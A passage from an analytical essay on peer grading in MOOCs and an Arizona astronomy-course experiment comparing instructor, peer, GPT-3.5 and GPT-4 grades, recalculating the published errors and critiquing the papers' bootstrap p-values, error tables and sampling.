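4. Average the adjusted grades together with the class mean, because four grades are thin evidence. If the class mean is 70 and true scores have a standard deviation of 10, the class mean counts as much as one grade. The result is (70 + 74 + 80 + 82 + 90) / 5, or 79.2. Coursera's median would be 81.
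5. Go back to step 2 with the new scores, and repeat until the numbers settle.

The full model gives more weight to reliable graders in step 4. A grader whose errors have a standard deviation of 5 points gets four times the weight of one whose errors have a standard deviation of 10. Piech and colleagues also tried a version that tied students' reliability as graders to the grades on their own assignments, since good students tended to grade more consistently.

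To test the models, the researchers took the submissions with about 160 peer grades each, drew four of those grades at random, and checked how close each method came to the true score. In the first run of the class, the best model had a root-mean-square error of 5.30 percentage points, compared with 7.95 for the median, a reduction of 33 percent. In the second run, which they had set aside until the models were final, the error fell from 6.43 to 4.73, a reduction of 26 percent (the paper prints 31), and the share of grades within 10 points of the true score rose from 88 to 97 percent. The simplest model, which estimates bias but treats all graders as equally reliable, achieved about 95 percent of the improvement; four or five grades per student are too few to distinguish reliable graders from lucky ones.

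Piech and colleagues defined a submission's "true score" as the mean of all its peer grades, not the staff grade, because they thought that differences between the two mostly came from ambiguities in the rubric. Their correction therefore brings the grade from four peers closer to the grade that 160 peers would give, but it can't correct an error that the whole class shares. In the first run, the uncorrected median was within 10 points of the mean of all peer grades 81 percent of the time, but Kulkarni and colleagues had found it within 10 percent of the staff grade only 57 percent of the time.

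Estimating bias also may not account for all of the improvement credited to it. The simplest model averages the grades instead of taking the median, as Coursera does, and pulls the result towards the class mean. Either change could reduce the error by itself, particularly when the target is a mean. *Peer Grading in a Course on Algorithms and Data Structures* (2015) reports that machine-learning methods did not improve on simple baselines. Paul, Mantravadi and colleagues list some successes measured against instructors, including a scheme that raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.77 by weighting graders by their engagement and performance, but they conclude that no weighting method is best everywhere. All of these schemes are also harder to explain to a student than a median.

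### Engagement and completion

Instructors have reasons to use peer grading that don't depend on its accuracy. In *Peer assessment in MOOCs*, a review of research from 2014 to 2020, Gamage, Staubitz and Whiting (2021) identified learning through peer evaluation, team assignments and the social side of the process as the directions for improvement. In the 2015 astronomy session, Formanek and colleagues found that taking part in the first peer-graded assignment was the best predictor of finishing the course. Students who did well on it were also more engaged afterwards.

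The finding doesn't establish that peer grading keeps people in the course. Someone who writes an essay in the first weeks of a free course, and then reads several more by strangers, was probably more committed to begin with. The course rules may also explain part of the link, since Impey and colleagues say that learners in their courses must grade peers to complete them. And taking part means both writing and grading, so any benefit could come from the writing alone. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to assign everyone the same essay and randomly choose who grades classmates.

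Piech and colleagues found a related pattern in the design class when they predicted which students would submit the next assignment. They measured success by the chance that the prediction ranks a random student who continues above a random one who drops out. That figure was 0.93 using only a student's grades, and 0.98 when they added how biased and how reliable the student was as a grader. Careful grading is evidently a sign of engagement, but this result doesn't show that it causes engagement.

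Students mostly speak well of peer grading. In the mapping course, 63 percent of respondents said it made them feel more engaged, and 70 percent wanted to keep it. In the design class, a fifth of students assessed more submissions than required, and respondents said they learned more from assessing others than from assessing themselves. But both surveys came at the end of the course, when most of the people who disliked it had presumably left. Impey and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Kruchinin in which MOOCs with automated grading had higher completion rates.

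The evidence that peer assessment improves learning is stronger than the evidence that it improves completion. *The impact of formative peer feedback on higher education students' academic writing* pools 24 studies and finds that the writing of students who engaged in peer feedback improved by 0.91 standard deviations more than that of control groups without feedback, with a confidence interval from 0.41 to 1.42. The advantage over students who assessed their own work was 0.33, with an interval that almost reaches zero. The participants were university students rather than MOOC learners, and they exchanged feedback on drafts and essays. *Students' Perceptions of Peer Grading* (Paul et al., 2026) calls grading the more contentious part of peer assessment. An instructor who wants the learning benefit could have students comment on one another's work without setting the grade.

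## What did the astronomy-course experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 find?

In 2024 the Arizona group compared the grades that the instructor, peers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave to the same student answers. Two papers describe the experiment. Golchin and colleagues (final version published January 2025) cover both models, while Impey and colleagues look more closely at GPT-4. When the prompt included the instructor's rubric, GPT-4's grades were closer to the instructor's than the peers' grades were on all 12 questions. GPT-3.5 did no better than peers with that rubric, and it was more accurate without the rubric.

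### Questions, graders and prompts

The researchers chose ten answers to each of the 12 questions, 120 in all, to cover a range of peer grades. Five questions came from the introductory astronomy course. In the first, worth 6 points, students had to explain how astronomy differs from a laboratory science and how they would answer a friend who sees Stonehenge as evidence of visiting aliens. The other four are worth 9 points each and cover telescopes, planets around other stars, the lives of stars, and the origin and contents of the universe.

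The three astrobiology questions are worth 10 points each. Students first use graphs to explain how astronomers detected two exoplanets and to decide which one is more like Earth. They then assess what two invented students, Yousef and Lora, say about liquid water on three planets. In the last question, they use a data table to argue whether a planet could have life and how far that life might have evolved.

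The four history and philosophy questions are worth 4 points each. One is the question about the Enlightenment, liberty and science. The others are about what astronomy meant to nomads in 20,000 BC, what philosophical problems arise if the universe has a beginning but no end, and what would follow if the universe were eternal and unchanging.

Matthew Wenger, an instructor on the courses and a co-author of both papers, graded all 120 answers with rubrics he had written. Another author gave him the answers without any grades. The peers had used the same rubrics, with four graders per answer in the introductory course and three in the other two.

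The models were gpt-4-0613 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0613. Each graded every answer three times: once with only the model answer, once with the instructor's rubric added, and once with GPT-4's rubric in place of the instructor's. That makes 720 grades.

The researchers had GPT-4 write rubrics from the questions, the model answers and the points available. They told it that the astrobiology course was for undergraduates majoring in astronomy, although the course is for people with no background in science. GPT-4's rubrics weighted the work differently from the instructor's. For the exoplanet question, the instructor gives 4 points for the detection methods, 2 for the planets' physical characteristics, 1 for choosing the Earth-like planet, 2 for clear writing and 1 for using the graphs. GPT-4 gave 2 points to each of five criteria, which included choosing the Earth-like planet but had none specifically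 for clear writing.

For history and philosophy, GPT-4 wrote nearly the same rubric four times. The rubric gives one point each for understanding the topic, using course material, being clear and complete, and being original and creative. The instructor's rubric has no criterion for originality.

The prompts with a rubric also told the models to follow it when deducting points. Golchin and colleagues mention a pilot study in which the phrase "step by step" brought grades closer to the instructor's than a plain prompt did, but they give no figures. The models gave the grade before the reasons, but the phrase could still have had this effect because it was in the prompt, which the models processed before producing the grade.

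Stahl, Biermann and colleagues (2024) reversed this order in some of the prompts in *Exploring LLM Prompting Strategies for Joint Essay Scoring and Feedback Generation*, asking for the explanation first so that the model would not pick a wrong score and then justify it. The order can change the score considerably. *LLM as a Scorer* (2024) tested the same two model versions as the astronomy experiment on machine-written dialogues, and in one output format GPT-4's mean score was 5.34 with the reasons first and 3.26 with the score first. That test had no instructor grades to match, so it doesn't show which order would have worked better in Arizona.

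### Two answers in detail

The instructor gave 6 out of 9 to the telescope answer that GPT-4 misread. GPT-4 gave it 6 with the rubric and 7 without it. Golchin and colleagues present this as an example of a rubric bringing the model's grade into line with the instructor's.

GPT-4's total of 6 matched the instructor's partly by luck. GPT-4 gave the three parts 2, 3 and 1 points, although the rubric has no 1-point level. With either neighbouring level for the third part, its total would have been 5 or 7. An instructor who follows the rubric can reach 6 only with three 2s, or with two 3s and a 0, so the instructor and GPT-4 must have disagreed about at least two of the three parts.

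An earlier version of the paper, Golchin, Garuda and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models As MOOCs Graders*, has another example, an answer to the exoplanet question. The model answer puts the planets' orbital periods at about 200 days and 6 days. According to GPT-4's explanation, the student had written that the radial velocity of one star "lasts" nearly 275 days and that of the other 11 days. (Radial velocity is the star's speed towards or away from the observer, which rises and falls as the planet orbits.)

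With only the model answer, GPT-4 gave this student 9 out of 10. It deducted a point because the figures should have described the planets' orbital periods, but it gave the correct periods as 275 and 11 days, which contradicted the model answer in its prompt. With the instructor's rubric, GPT-4 gave the answer 10 out of 10 and did not mention the figures. The rubric awards a point for using data from the graphs and has no separate criterion for reading them correctly, so the full marks are easier to defend than GPT-4's explanation for the 9.

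### Averages and errors

The table below shows the average grade for each question. The figure in brackets is the MAE. Both models had the instructor's rubric.

| Question | Points | Instructor | Peers | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy 1 | 6 | 3.90 | 5.15 (1.85) | 4.40 (1.30) | 2.90 (1.40) |
| Astronomy 2 | 9 | 8.20 | 7.55 (1.25) | 8.30 (0.50) | 8.30 (0.90) |
| Astronomy 3 | 9 | 7.50 | 7.40 (0.70) | 7.30 (0.40) | 7.20 (0.90) |
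| Astronomy 4 | 9 | 7.40 | 7.45 (1.15) | 6.90 (0.70) | 7.10 (0.70) |
| Astronomy 5 | 9 | 5.50 | 7.40 (2.10) | 5.90 (1.40) | 7.40 (2.30) |
| Astrobiology 1 | 10 | 6.80 | 7.50 (1.30) | 7.10 (0.70) | 6.70 (1.30) |
| Astrobiology 2 | 10 | 6.70 | 7.45 (1.35) | 7.40 (1.10) | 7.30 (1.00) |
| Astrobiology 3 | 10 | 7.90 | 9.05 (1.85) | 7.50 (1.80) | 6.50 (2.00) |
| History 1 | 4 | 3.50 | 3.60 (0.70) | 3.20 (0.50) | 2.00 (1.50) |
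| History 2 | 4 | 2.40 | 3.70 (1.30) | 3.10 (1.10) | 1.80 (1.20) |
| History 3 | 4 | 2.70 | 3.40 (1.30) | 3.20 (0.70) | 1.20 (1.50) |
| History 4 | 4 | 2.40 | 3.80 (1.40) | 2.70 (0.90) | 1.10 (1.30) |

(For the last history question, Golchin and colleagues print an instructor average of 2.20. Only the 2.40 that Impey and colleagues give is compatible with the errors, because an average error cannot be smaller than the difference between the averages.)

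GPT-4 has a smaller error than the peers in every row, though the difference is only 0.05 points on the third astrobiology question. With just the model answer in its prompt, GPT-4 did better than the peers on ten questions and worse on two.

On the fourth astronomy question, the peers' average grade is within 0.05 points of the instructor's, but a typical peer grade is off by more than a point. Similarly, GPT-4's average on the third astrobiology question is only 0.4 points from the instructor's, and Impey and colleagues describe the agreement as excellent, but GPT-4's error of 1.80 is its largest in the table. The instructor's grades had a standard deviation of 2.70 and GPT-4's only 1.28, so GPT-4 must have graded some weak answers too high, some strong ones too low, or both.

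Impey and colleagues also report root-mean-square differences between GPT-4 and the instructor, such as 0.38 points in astronomy with the instructor's rubric. These figures compare the average grades for each question, so most of the errors on individual answers cancel out. The same calculation gives 1.06 points for peers, so GPT-4 is clearly closer to the instructor on this measure too.

Golchin and colleagues average the MAE over all 12 questions and get 1.35 points for peers. For GPT-4 they get 1.01 with the model answer alone, 0.92 with the instructor's rubric and 0.94 with GPT-4's own rubric. The corresponding figures for GPT-3.5 are 1.18, 1.33 and 1.37. These averages give too little weight to errors on the history questions because the courses use different grading scales. One point is a quarter of the grade on a history question but a tenth on an astrobiology question.

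Dividing each error by the points available makes errors on different questions comparable. The papers don't do this, but they give the figures needed to do it. The next table gives the results as percentages of the points available, with the bias in the last column.

| Grader | Astronomy | Astrobiology | History | All 12 questions | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peers | 18% | 15% | 29% | 21% | +12% |
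| GPT-4, model answer only | 10% | 16% | 23% | 16% | +10% |
| GPT-4, instructor's rubric | 11% | 12% | 20% | 14% | +4% |
| GPT-4, GPT-4's rubric | 10% | 15% | 18% | 14% | +4% |
| GPT-3.5, model answer only | 13% | 19% | 19% | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5, instructor's rubric | 15% | 14% | 34% | 21% | −11% |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4's rubric | 15% | 24% | 22% | 19% | −7% |

On a 9-point assignment, the peers' error of 21 percent is about 1.9 points, and the 14 percent error of GPT-4 with a rubric is about 1.3 points, or about a third less. The group's conference paper, *Using Machine Learning for Automated Grading of Student Science Writing* (2024), describes both models as more reliable than peer grading. This is true of GPT-4 with any of the three prompts but only partly true of GPT-3.5, which had the same overall error as the peers when it used the instructor's rubric.

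When given only the model answer, GPT-3.5 had no overall bias, but its grades were off by 17 percent on average. On the first astronomy question, its grades averaged 4.50 out of 6, with a standard deviation of 0.50. If it used whole points, it gave all ten answers a 4 or a 5. The instructor's grades for the same answers had a standard deviation of 1.70.

Golchin and colleagues noticed that both models generally avoided extreme grades, most of all when the prompt had no rubric. The models gave full marks less often than the instructor and rarely gave a zero where he did. This compressed the range of grades, though less than Grader B did.

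### What the rubrics changed

Golchin and colleagues' error figures show that rubrics brought GPT-4's grades closer to the instructor's, but not GPT-3.5's. GPT-3.5's overall error rose from 17 percent to 21 percent with the instructor's rubric and to 19 percent with GPT-4's rubric. The paper nonetheless concludes that rubrics brought both models' grades closer to the instructor's.

A rubric most clearly made GPT-4 less generous, but even GPT-4 became only slightly more accurate. With only the model answer, it was more lenient than the instructor on 11 of the 12 questions and equal on the other, and its bias was +10 percent. A rubric reduced the bias to +4 percent, but the average error fell only from 16 to 14 percent. GPT-4's grades were then closer to the instructor's overall, but it still misjudged many individual answers. Impey and colleagues' significance tests on the combined grades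 detected a difference from the instructor only when GPT-4 had no rubric.

The benefit of the instructor's rubric also depended on the course. The rubric reduced GPT-4's error from 16 to 12 percent in astrobiology and from 23 to 20 percent in history, but in astronomy the error rose slightly. One plausible reason is that the astrobiology rubrics contain far more information than the astronomy ones. They describe up to five levels for each criterion and show how the 10 points are divided. Most astronomy rubrics repeat a general formula about correct answers and good explanations, which adds little to a model answer.

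The results for the exoplanet question somewhat support this explanation. GPT-4 was off by an average of 1.70 points with no rubric, 1.30 with its own and 0.70 with the instructor's. Its own rubric gave it criteria but weighted them differently from the instructor. On the question about Yousef and Lora, the average errors were 1.40, 1.20 and 1.10, in the same order. With ten answers per question, though, one or two odd grades could produce differences of this size.

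Across all 12 questions, GPT-4's own rubrics worked about as well as the instructor's. Golchin and colleagues see this as promising for instructors who have a model answer but no rubric. GPT-4 needed the model answer to write and apply the rubric, so this result doesn't show that it could grade from the question alone.

Almost all of the increase in GPT-3.5's error when it used the instructor's rubric came from the history and philosophy course, where the error rose from 19 to 34 percent. In the other two courses together, the error was about 15 percent with or without the rubric.

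The first history question is the most striking case. GPT-3.5 gave all ten answers 2 out of 4. The instructor's average and standard deviation, together with a rubric that allows only whole points, imply that he gave six of those answers a 4, three a 3 and one a 2. So GPT-3.5 agreed with him once, and its grades contained no information about which answers were better. On the third question its grades did vary, but none was higher than the instructor's. (Its average error there is exactly as large as the difference between the averages, which is only possible if every error is in the same direction or zero.)

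The papers don't explain why GPT-3.5 became so harsh. Part of the reason may be the rubric's point for stating the chosen question, which GPT-3.5 might have applied more strictly than the instructor did. But that could lower a grade by only one point, and on the last history question, GPT-3.5's average fell by 1.9 points with the rubric, from 3.00 to 1.10. GPT-3.5 must also have become stricter about the quality of the answers. GPT-4 wasn't this harsh with the same rubric, and its average on that question was 2.70.

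Golchin and colleagues also report that GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 with all three prompts, especially in history, but GPT-3.5 had the smaller error in history when given only the model answer (19 percent, compared with GPT-4's 23). With that prompt, GPT-3.5 was closer to the instructor on three of the four questions, mainly because GPT-4 was so generous. GPT-4 had a large advantage in history only when the prompt included the instructor's rubric, mostly because GPT-3.5 did worse with the rubric.

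### Why history and philosophy was hardest

The peers' error was 29 percent in history and philosophy, nearly twice their error in astrobiology. GPT-4 with the instructor's rubric also did worst in history and philosophy. Impey and colleagues point out that the subject is broad and conceptually difficult, and that a good answer may rely on plausible speculation as much as on expert consensus.

This affects both the model answer and the rubric that a grader receives. The model answer for a question about telescopes contains most of the facts a student could be expected to mention, but for a question about nomads in 20,000 BC, it is one good argument among many, and a student who makes a different one may deserve the same grade. The rubric is also less specific, because students choose from several questions and the instructor wrote general criteria that apply to all of them. An answer gets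 2 of the 3 points for content if it has only one of two faults: being incomplete or unclear, or not referring to the course. The grader has to decide how thorough an answer must be, and on a 4-point question one level is worth 25 percent of the grade.

Peers mostly resolved such doubts in the student's favour. Across the four history questions, they gave 91 percent of the available points on average, and the instructor gave 69 percent. On the question about an eternal universe, the peers' average of 3.80 and standard deviation of 0.60 imply that they gave nine of the ten answers full marks. The instructor's average was 2.40.

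In history, GPT-4 was less lenient than the peers, but it may not have been very good at telling strong answers from weak ones. Suppose a grader gave every answer to a question the instructor's average grade for that question, without reading the answers. This grader's error would be the average distance of the instructor's grades from their mean, which Impey and colleagues report. For the history questions, that error would be 12 to 20 percent, depending on the question. GPT-4 with the instructor's rubric did worse, with errors of 13 to 28 percent.

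In the other two courses, GPT-4 did much better than the benchmark. Its average error was 11 percent on the astronomy questions, where the benchmark's would be 11 to 24 percent, and 12 percent on the astrobiology questions, where the benchmark's would be 23 to 30 percent. The benchmark is harder to beat in the history course because the instructor's grades were closer together. Even so, the history result is weak evidence that GPT-4 could judge that kind of writing, though it did better than the peer graders on all four questions.

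GPT-4's error in the history course was lowest, at 18 percent, when it used its own rubrics. This is a little surprising, because a quarter of the grade in those rubrics is for originality and creativity, and Impey and colleagues think current models cannot properly evaluate creative work. They expect models to be better suited to assignments that ask students to remember, understand, apply, analyse or evaluate existing knowledge. The gap between 18 and 20 percent is too small to show that the originality criterion helped.

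### Differences for individual students

Impey and colleagues also compared the grades answer by answer, using GPT-4 with the instructor's rubric. They subtracted GPT-4's grade from the instructor's, then did the same with the peer grade. The table shows their results as percentages of the points available, with the signs reversed so that a positive bias again means leniency. The spread is the standard deviation of the differences.

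| Course | GPT-4 bias | GPT-4 spread | Peer bias | Peer spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | +1 | 15 | +7 | 26 |
| Astrobiology | +2 | 17 | +9 | 20 |
| History and philosophy | +8 | 22 | +22 | 27 |

In astronomy, the peers' main problem was inconsistency. Subtracting 7 percent from every peer grade would remove their bias but leave the spread at 26 percent, far above GPT-4's 15 percent. In history, leniency explains much more of the peers' disadvantage, and a similar correction would leave them only somewhat less accurate than GPT-4. In astrobiology, the peers and GPT-4 have similar spreads.

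If differences from the instructor's grades in the astronomy course follow a normal distribution, about 95 percent of GPT-4's grades on a 9-point assignment fall between 2.6 points below the instructor's grade and 2.7 points above it. For peer grades, the range is 4 points below to 5.2 above. GPT-4 clearly tracks the instructor more closely than peers do, but an error of 2 points would not be unusual.

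One astrobiology answer was exceptionally long and rambling, with a great deal of irrelevant information. The instructor recognised that it was largely incorrect, but the peers gave it full marks and GPT-4 gave it a much higher grade than he did. Across the experiment, Golchin and colleagues found that GPT-4 graded very short answers well but had difficulty with very long ones.

This may be because a long answer is likely to include something relevant to each criterion, and a grader who looks for those passages may overlook the errors around them. Tired or hurried classmates could make the same mistake. If this explanation is right, students could raise their grades by padding their answers, although the experiment didn't test this. Impey and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers fooled automated graders and that their own study doesn't address the problem.

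### Feedback

Golchin and colleagues found that many peer graders left no comments, or comments too brief to help a student improve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 explained every grade. Their explanations suited the subject, were specific enough to account for the lost points, and referred to the criteria when the prompt included a rubric. With the instructor's rubric, GPT-4's feedback often matched the instructor's, including the reasons for particular deductions. Wenger's poster, *Assessing Student Writing Assignments with Large Language Models* (2024), also describes the models' feedback as accurate and similar to that of instructors.

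The evidence that the models' feedback was more complete than the peers' is fairly convincing, because the models gave detailed explanations while some peers left the comment box empty. The evidence that it was accurate is weaker. Course instructors reviewed the models' grades and comments question by question, but the researchers summarise the instructors' impressions without saying how many comments were correct. GPT-4's explanations for the telescope and exoplanet answers both contain clear mistakes.

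Such a mistake can do harm even when the grade is reasonable. GPT-4 gave the telescope answer a 6, the same grade as the instructor, but advised the student to add something that was already there. Impey and colleagues plan to compare the reasoning of instructors and models in later work. The experiment used answers that students had already submitted for peer grading, so it could not show whether GPT-4's comments would have helped them write better answers.

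## How much of that result do the data support?

The published figures support the claim that GPT-4's grades were closer to the instructor's than the peers' were. They don't support the broader claim that no grader's averages differed significantly from the instructor's, because the test behind that claim apparently could not detect a difference, however large. Neither paper lists the individual grades for the 120 answers, so anyone checking the results has to recalculate them from the averages, standard deviations and errors, and can only infer how the researchers got some of their numbers.

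### P-values that could never be significant

For each question, Golchin and colleagues compared the instructor's average grade with the peers' average and with both models' averages under each of the three prompts. That makes 84 comparisons, and the p-values run from 0.48 to 1.00. The paper concludes that models, like peers, can produce grades consistent with the instructor's. (One caption has the rule backwards. It says that none of the p-values exceeds 0.05, when all of them do.)

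These p-values are too high to be believable. If two graders really had equal averages, the p-value would be about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. So the chance that all 12 of the peers' p-values would be 0.48 or higher is 0.52¹², or about 4 in 10,000.

The second history question shows the problem most clearly. The instructor's grades averaged 2.40 out of 4 (standard deviation 0.92), and the peers' grades averaged 3.70 (standard deviation 0.64). With ten answers, the standard errors of these averages are about 0.31 and 0.21, which combine to √(0.31² + 0.21²), or 0.37. The 1.30-point gap is therefore about 3.5 standard errors, and an ordinary t-test gives a p-value of about 0.003, compared with the published value of 0.50.

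The likely explanation is a missing step in the bootstrap, the resampling method that the researchers used. A bootstrap test of this gap should work as follows:

1. Draw ten of the instructor's grades at random, allowing repeats, and ten of the peers' grades in the same way.
2. Calculate the difference between the two averages, and repeat the process 10,000 times. The resampled differences will cluster around the observed gap of 1.30.
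3. Subtract 1.30 from all of them, so that they cluster around zero, as they would if the graders really had equal averages.
4. Count how many are now at least 1.30 in either direction. Only a few of the 10,000 will be.

Without step 3, the resampled differences centre on 1.30, so about half of them are above it and the p-value is about 0.50, as published. If the observed gap is zero, every resampled difference is at least zero, so the p-value is 1.00. Three of the 84 comparisons have equal averages, and each has a published p-value of 1.00.

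For gaps in between, the faulty procedure would give approximately

p ≈ 0.5 + Φ(−2d/s)

where d is the observed gap, s is its standard error, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The formula gives 0.65 for the peers on the first astrobiology question and 0.94 on the third astronomy question, where the paper prints 0.66 and 0.95. It comes within 0.08 of the published value in all 24 comparisons that involve peers or GPT-4 with the instructor's rubric. The papers don't describe the calculation in enough detail to settle the matter, but the fit is hard to explain otherwise.

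A test like this can never reject the null hypothesis. If the instructor gave all ten answers a 0 and the peers gave them all a 10, every resampled difference would be 10 and the p-value would be 1.00. Similarly, on the first history question, GPT-3.5 with the instructor's rubric gave every answer a 2 while the instructor's average was 3.50, and the published p-value is 0.61.

Ordinary t-tests on the published averages do show significant differences from the instructor's grades, all in the history and philosophy course. The average grade differs significantly on two of the 12 questions for peers, three for GPT-4 with only the model answer, and three for GPT-3.5 with the instructor's rubric. For GPT-4 with either rubric, the average is not significantly different on any question. But a t-test on ten answers has little power. On the first astrobiology question, the difference between GPT-4's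 average and the instructor's would have had to exceed 3 points out of 10 to be significant. These t-tests also don't account for both graders marking the same answers, as a better test would.

### The Friedman test

Impey and colleagues repeat the faulty p-values for GPT-4 and the peers, but they also ran a Friedman test, which uses all 120 answers and ranks each answer's five grades from lowest to highest. The five grades are the instructor's, the peers', and GPT-4's under each of the three prompts. If no grader were consistently more generous than the others, each would have an average rank of about 3. The researchers chose this test because the grades bunched near the top of the scale, which violates the assumptions of more common tests.

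The paper then compares the graders in pairs. Peer grades and the grades GPT-4 gave with only the model answer both differed from the instructor's, with p-values below 0.001. GPT-4's grades with either rubric did not differ detectably from the instructor's, but they did differ from the peers'. One of the paper's tests therefore shows a clear difference between peer and instructor grades, while another never does. Of the two, the Friedman test is more credible.

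The p-value for GPT-4 with a rubric is 1.000 after the Bonferroni correction. With ten pairs of graders to compare, the correction multiplied each p-value by ten and capped the result at 1. Any original p-value of 0.1 or more therefore became 1.000, so this value doesn't mean that GPT-4's grades matched the instructor's perfectly.

When GPT-4 used the instructor's rubric, its grades averaged about 3.5 percent of the available points above the instructor's. The 95 percent confidence interval, estimated from the published differences for individual students, runs from roughly 0 to 7 percent. It widens to about −1 to 8 percent if the sample is taken to be the 12 questions instead of the 120 answers. GPT-4 with a rubric was therefore close to the instructor on average, and perhaps slightly lenient.

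Impey and colleagues ran the paired tests separately for each course and found no significant differences, and they attribute this to the small number of assignments. This is hard to reconcile with their other figures. In history and philosophy, the peers' grades were 22 percent higher than the instructor's on average, and the differences had a standard deviation of 27 percent. With 40 answers, the standard error is 27/√40, or 4.3 percent, so the gap is about five standard errors. Even GPT-4's smaller gap of 8 percent in that course is more than two standard errors.

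The Friedman test compares only generosity, though, so Grader C from the earlier example could pass it easily.

### Error tables that don't measure errors on answers

Golchin and colleagues published two tables of mean absolute errors. In the original table, the error is 1.35 points for peers and 0.92 for GPT-4 with the instructor's rubric. In the other, which uses bootstrap resampling, it is 2.09 for peers and 2.01 for GPT-4. GPT-4's error is therefore more than twice as large in the bootstrap table, and its advantage over peers is only 0.08 points, compared with 0.43 in the original.

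Resampling shouldn't change the average error this much. If each draw keeps an answer together with both of its grades, the average error over thousands of resamples will be almost the same as the original error. The researchers seem to have drawn the instructor's grades and the other grader's grades separately, pairing the instructor's grade for one student with, for example, a peer grade for another.

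Two cases support this explanation. GPT-3.5 gave every answer to the first history question the same grade, so shuffling its grades can't change its error, which is 1.50 in both tables. The peers' grades on that question provide a stricter check. The instructor apparently gave six 4s, three 3s and a 2, and the peers' average and standard deviation imply seven 4s, two 3s and a 2. Pairing each of the instructor's ten grades with each of the peers' ten gives an average gap of 0.64 points, which matches the bootstrapped table, while the original table has 0.70.

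Recalculation confirms that the root-mean-square table in Impey and colleagues is based on the average grade for each question. With the instructor's rubric, GPT-4's averages on the five astronomy questions differed from the instructor's by +0.5, +0.1, −0.2, −0.5 and +0.4. The root mean square of these differences is 0.38, which matches the published figure. For individual answers, the root-mean-square difference was about 1.3 points, judging by the published spread of 15 percent.

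Averaging first can also rank the prompts in the wrong order. For astrobiology, GPT-4's own rubric looks better in the table than the instructor's (0.37 compared with 0.50), but GPT-4's error on individual answers was smaller with the instructor's rubric.

Finally, the sources conflict on whether the instructor's average on the last history question was 2.20 or 2.40. The errors Golchin and colleagues report fit 2.40, but their p-values seem to use 2.20, since the comparison with another average of 2.20 has a p-value of 1.00. Impey and colleagues changed the average to 2.40 and revised the peers' p-value from 0.56 to 0.61, but left GPT-4's three p-values unchanged. This suggests that the tables come from two versions of the instructor's grades, though it barely affects the overall result.

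There doesn't appear to be a published correction or reply to either paper. Golchin and colleagues added the p-values and error tables late. Their first version, from February 2024, relied only on average grades to conclude that GPT-4 outperformed peers. The original error table, which they later put in an appendix, is much better evidence for that conclusion.

### The intraclass correlation of 0.92

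Impey and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.92, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.89 to 0.94, and take it as evidence that GPT-4 is at least as reliable as peers. But one coefficient for a whole group of graders can't show which graders are more reliable. Impey and colleagues also don't specify which grades they included or which version of the coefficient they used.

The figure is too high to describe agreement between single graders. The published standard deviations allow a rough estimate of the correlations, because the variance of the difference between two sets of grades equals the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. Across all 120 answers, with grades as percentages, the estimated correlation with the instructor's grades is about 0.76 for GPT-4 when given the instructor's rubric and 0.51 for peers. The estimate for peers is close to the 0.49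 that the group found in 2015.

The 0.92 would make sense as the reliability of the average of all five sets of grades, since averaging cancels some of each grader's errors. The corresponding reliability for a single grader is 0.92 / (5 − 4 × 0.92), or 0.70. Three of the five sets would then come from GPT-4, whose grades under different prompts probably resemble one another, which would raise both figures. The correlations of 0.76 and 0.51 are therefore more useful for comparing GPT-4 with peers, although they are only estimates.

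### Ten answers and one instructor

The sample was small for practical reasons. Impey and colleagues wanted about 100 answers because one instructor had to grade them all, and Golchin and colleagues mention the cost of using GPT-4. Taking ten answers to each of 12 questions, instead of 120 answers to one, also made it harder to pick a question that happened to favour the model, but it left the results for any single question very uncertain.

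The 10,000 resamples, which both papers present as a way to imitate the scale of a MOOC, only reuse the same ten answers. On the first astronomy question, for example, the bootstrap gives the instructor's average a standard error of 0.54, which is the standard deviation of 1.70 divided by √10. The researchers would have needed answers from more students to learn how GPT-4 handles thousands of them.

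A second instructor would have helped show whether GPT-4 judged the writing well or just reproduced the judgments of Wenger, the co-author who graded the answers. He graded blind, so he could not have adjusted his grades to make the peers look worse. But he wrote the rubrics, and GPT-4 had his model answer in every prompt. Impey and colleagues say the prompt with his rubric contained the same information peers had, yet they describe peers as receiving only the rubric and grading criteria. Some of GPT-4's advantage may come from the model answer, and peers might have graded better with it. Impey and colleagues also acknowledge that instructors are fallible and that they treated this one as perfect.

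A less obvious problem is that the answers were not a random sample. Most students in these courses get full marks, and when the researchers first tried a random sample, nearly all the grades were high. They therefore chose answers, without reading them, that had a wide spread of peer grades. All the answers came from students who had filled in an optional survey and agreed to take part in research, and these students may have been more committed than most.

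Choosing answers by their peer grades can make peers look less accurate because of regression to the mean. Suppose the average quality in a class is 90 percent, and quality and peer error each have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. An answer with a peer grade of 60 is then probably weak, and its graders were probably too harsh. On average, half of the 30-point shortfall is peer error, so a fair instructor would give such answers about 75. A sample with many of these answers exaggerates the peers' errors. GPT-4's grades played no part in the selection, so the sample would not exaggerate its errors in the same way.

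This effect probably doesn't explain GPT-4's advantage, because it should mainly add cases in which peers were too harsh, and the peers' main fault was leniency. Over-grading and under-grading can be calculated separately from the average error, which is their sum, and the bias, which is their difference. On average, peers over-graded by 16.6% of the available points and under-graded by 4.3%. GPT-4 with the instructor's rubric over-graded by 8.9% and under-graded by 5.4%. Since peers under-graded slightly less than GPT-4, all of GPT-4's advantage comes from giving fewer undeserved points. If anything, a random sample would probably have contained more cases in which peers generously gave full marks.

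The selection makes it hard to predict grading errors in an ordinary class, where most answers are good and a grader who gives nearly everyone full marks will often be right.

### What survives

Neither paper uses the sign test, a simple way to compare two graders. It counts the questions on which each grader had the smaller average error, and gives the probability of a split at least that uneven if both graders were equally likely to do better on any question.

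| Comparison | Smaller error | Equal | Larger error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with instructor's rubric vs peers | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.0005 |
| GPT-4 with its own rubric vs peers | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4 with model answer only vs peers | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3.5 with instructor's rubric vs peers | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4 vs GPT-3.5, both with instructor's rubric | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
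| GPT-4 with instructor's rubric vs model answer only | 5 | 0 | 7 | 0.77 |

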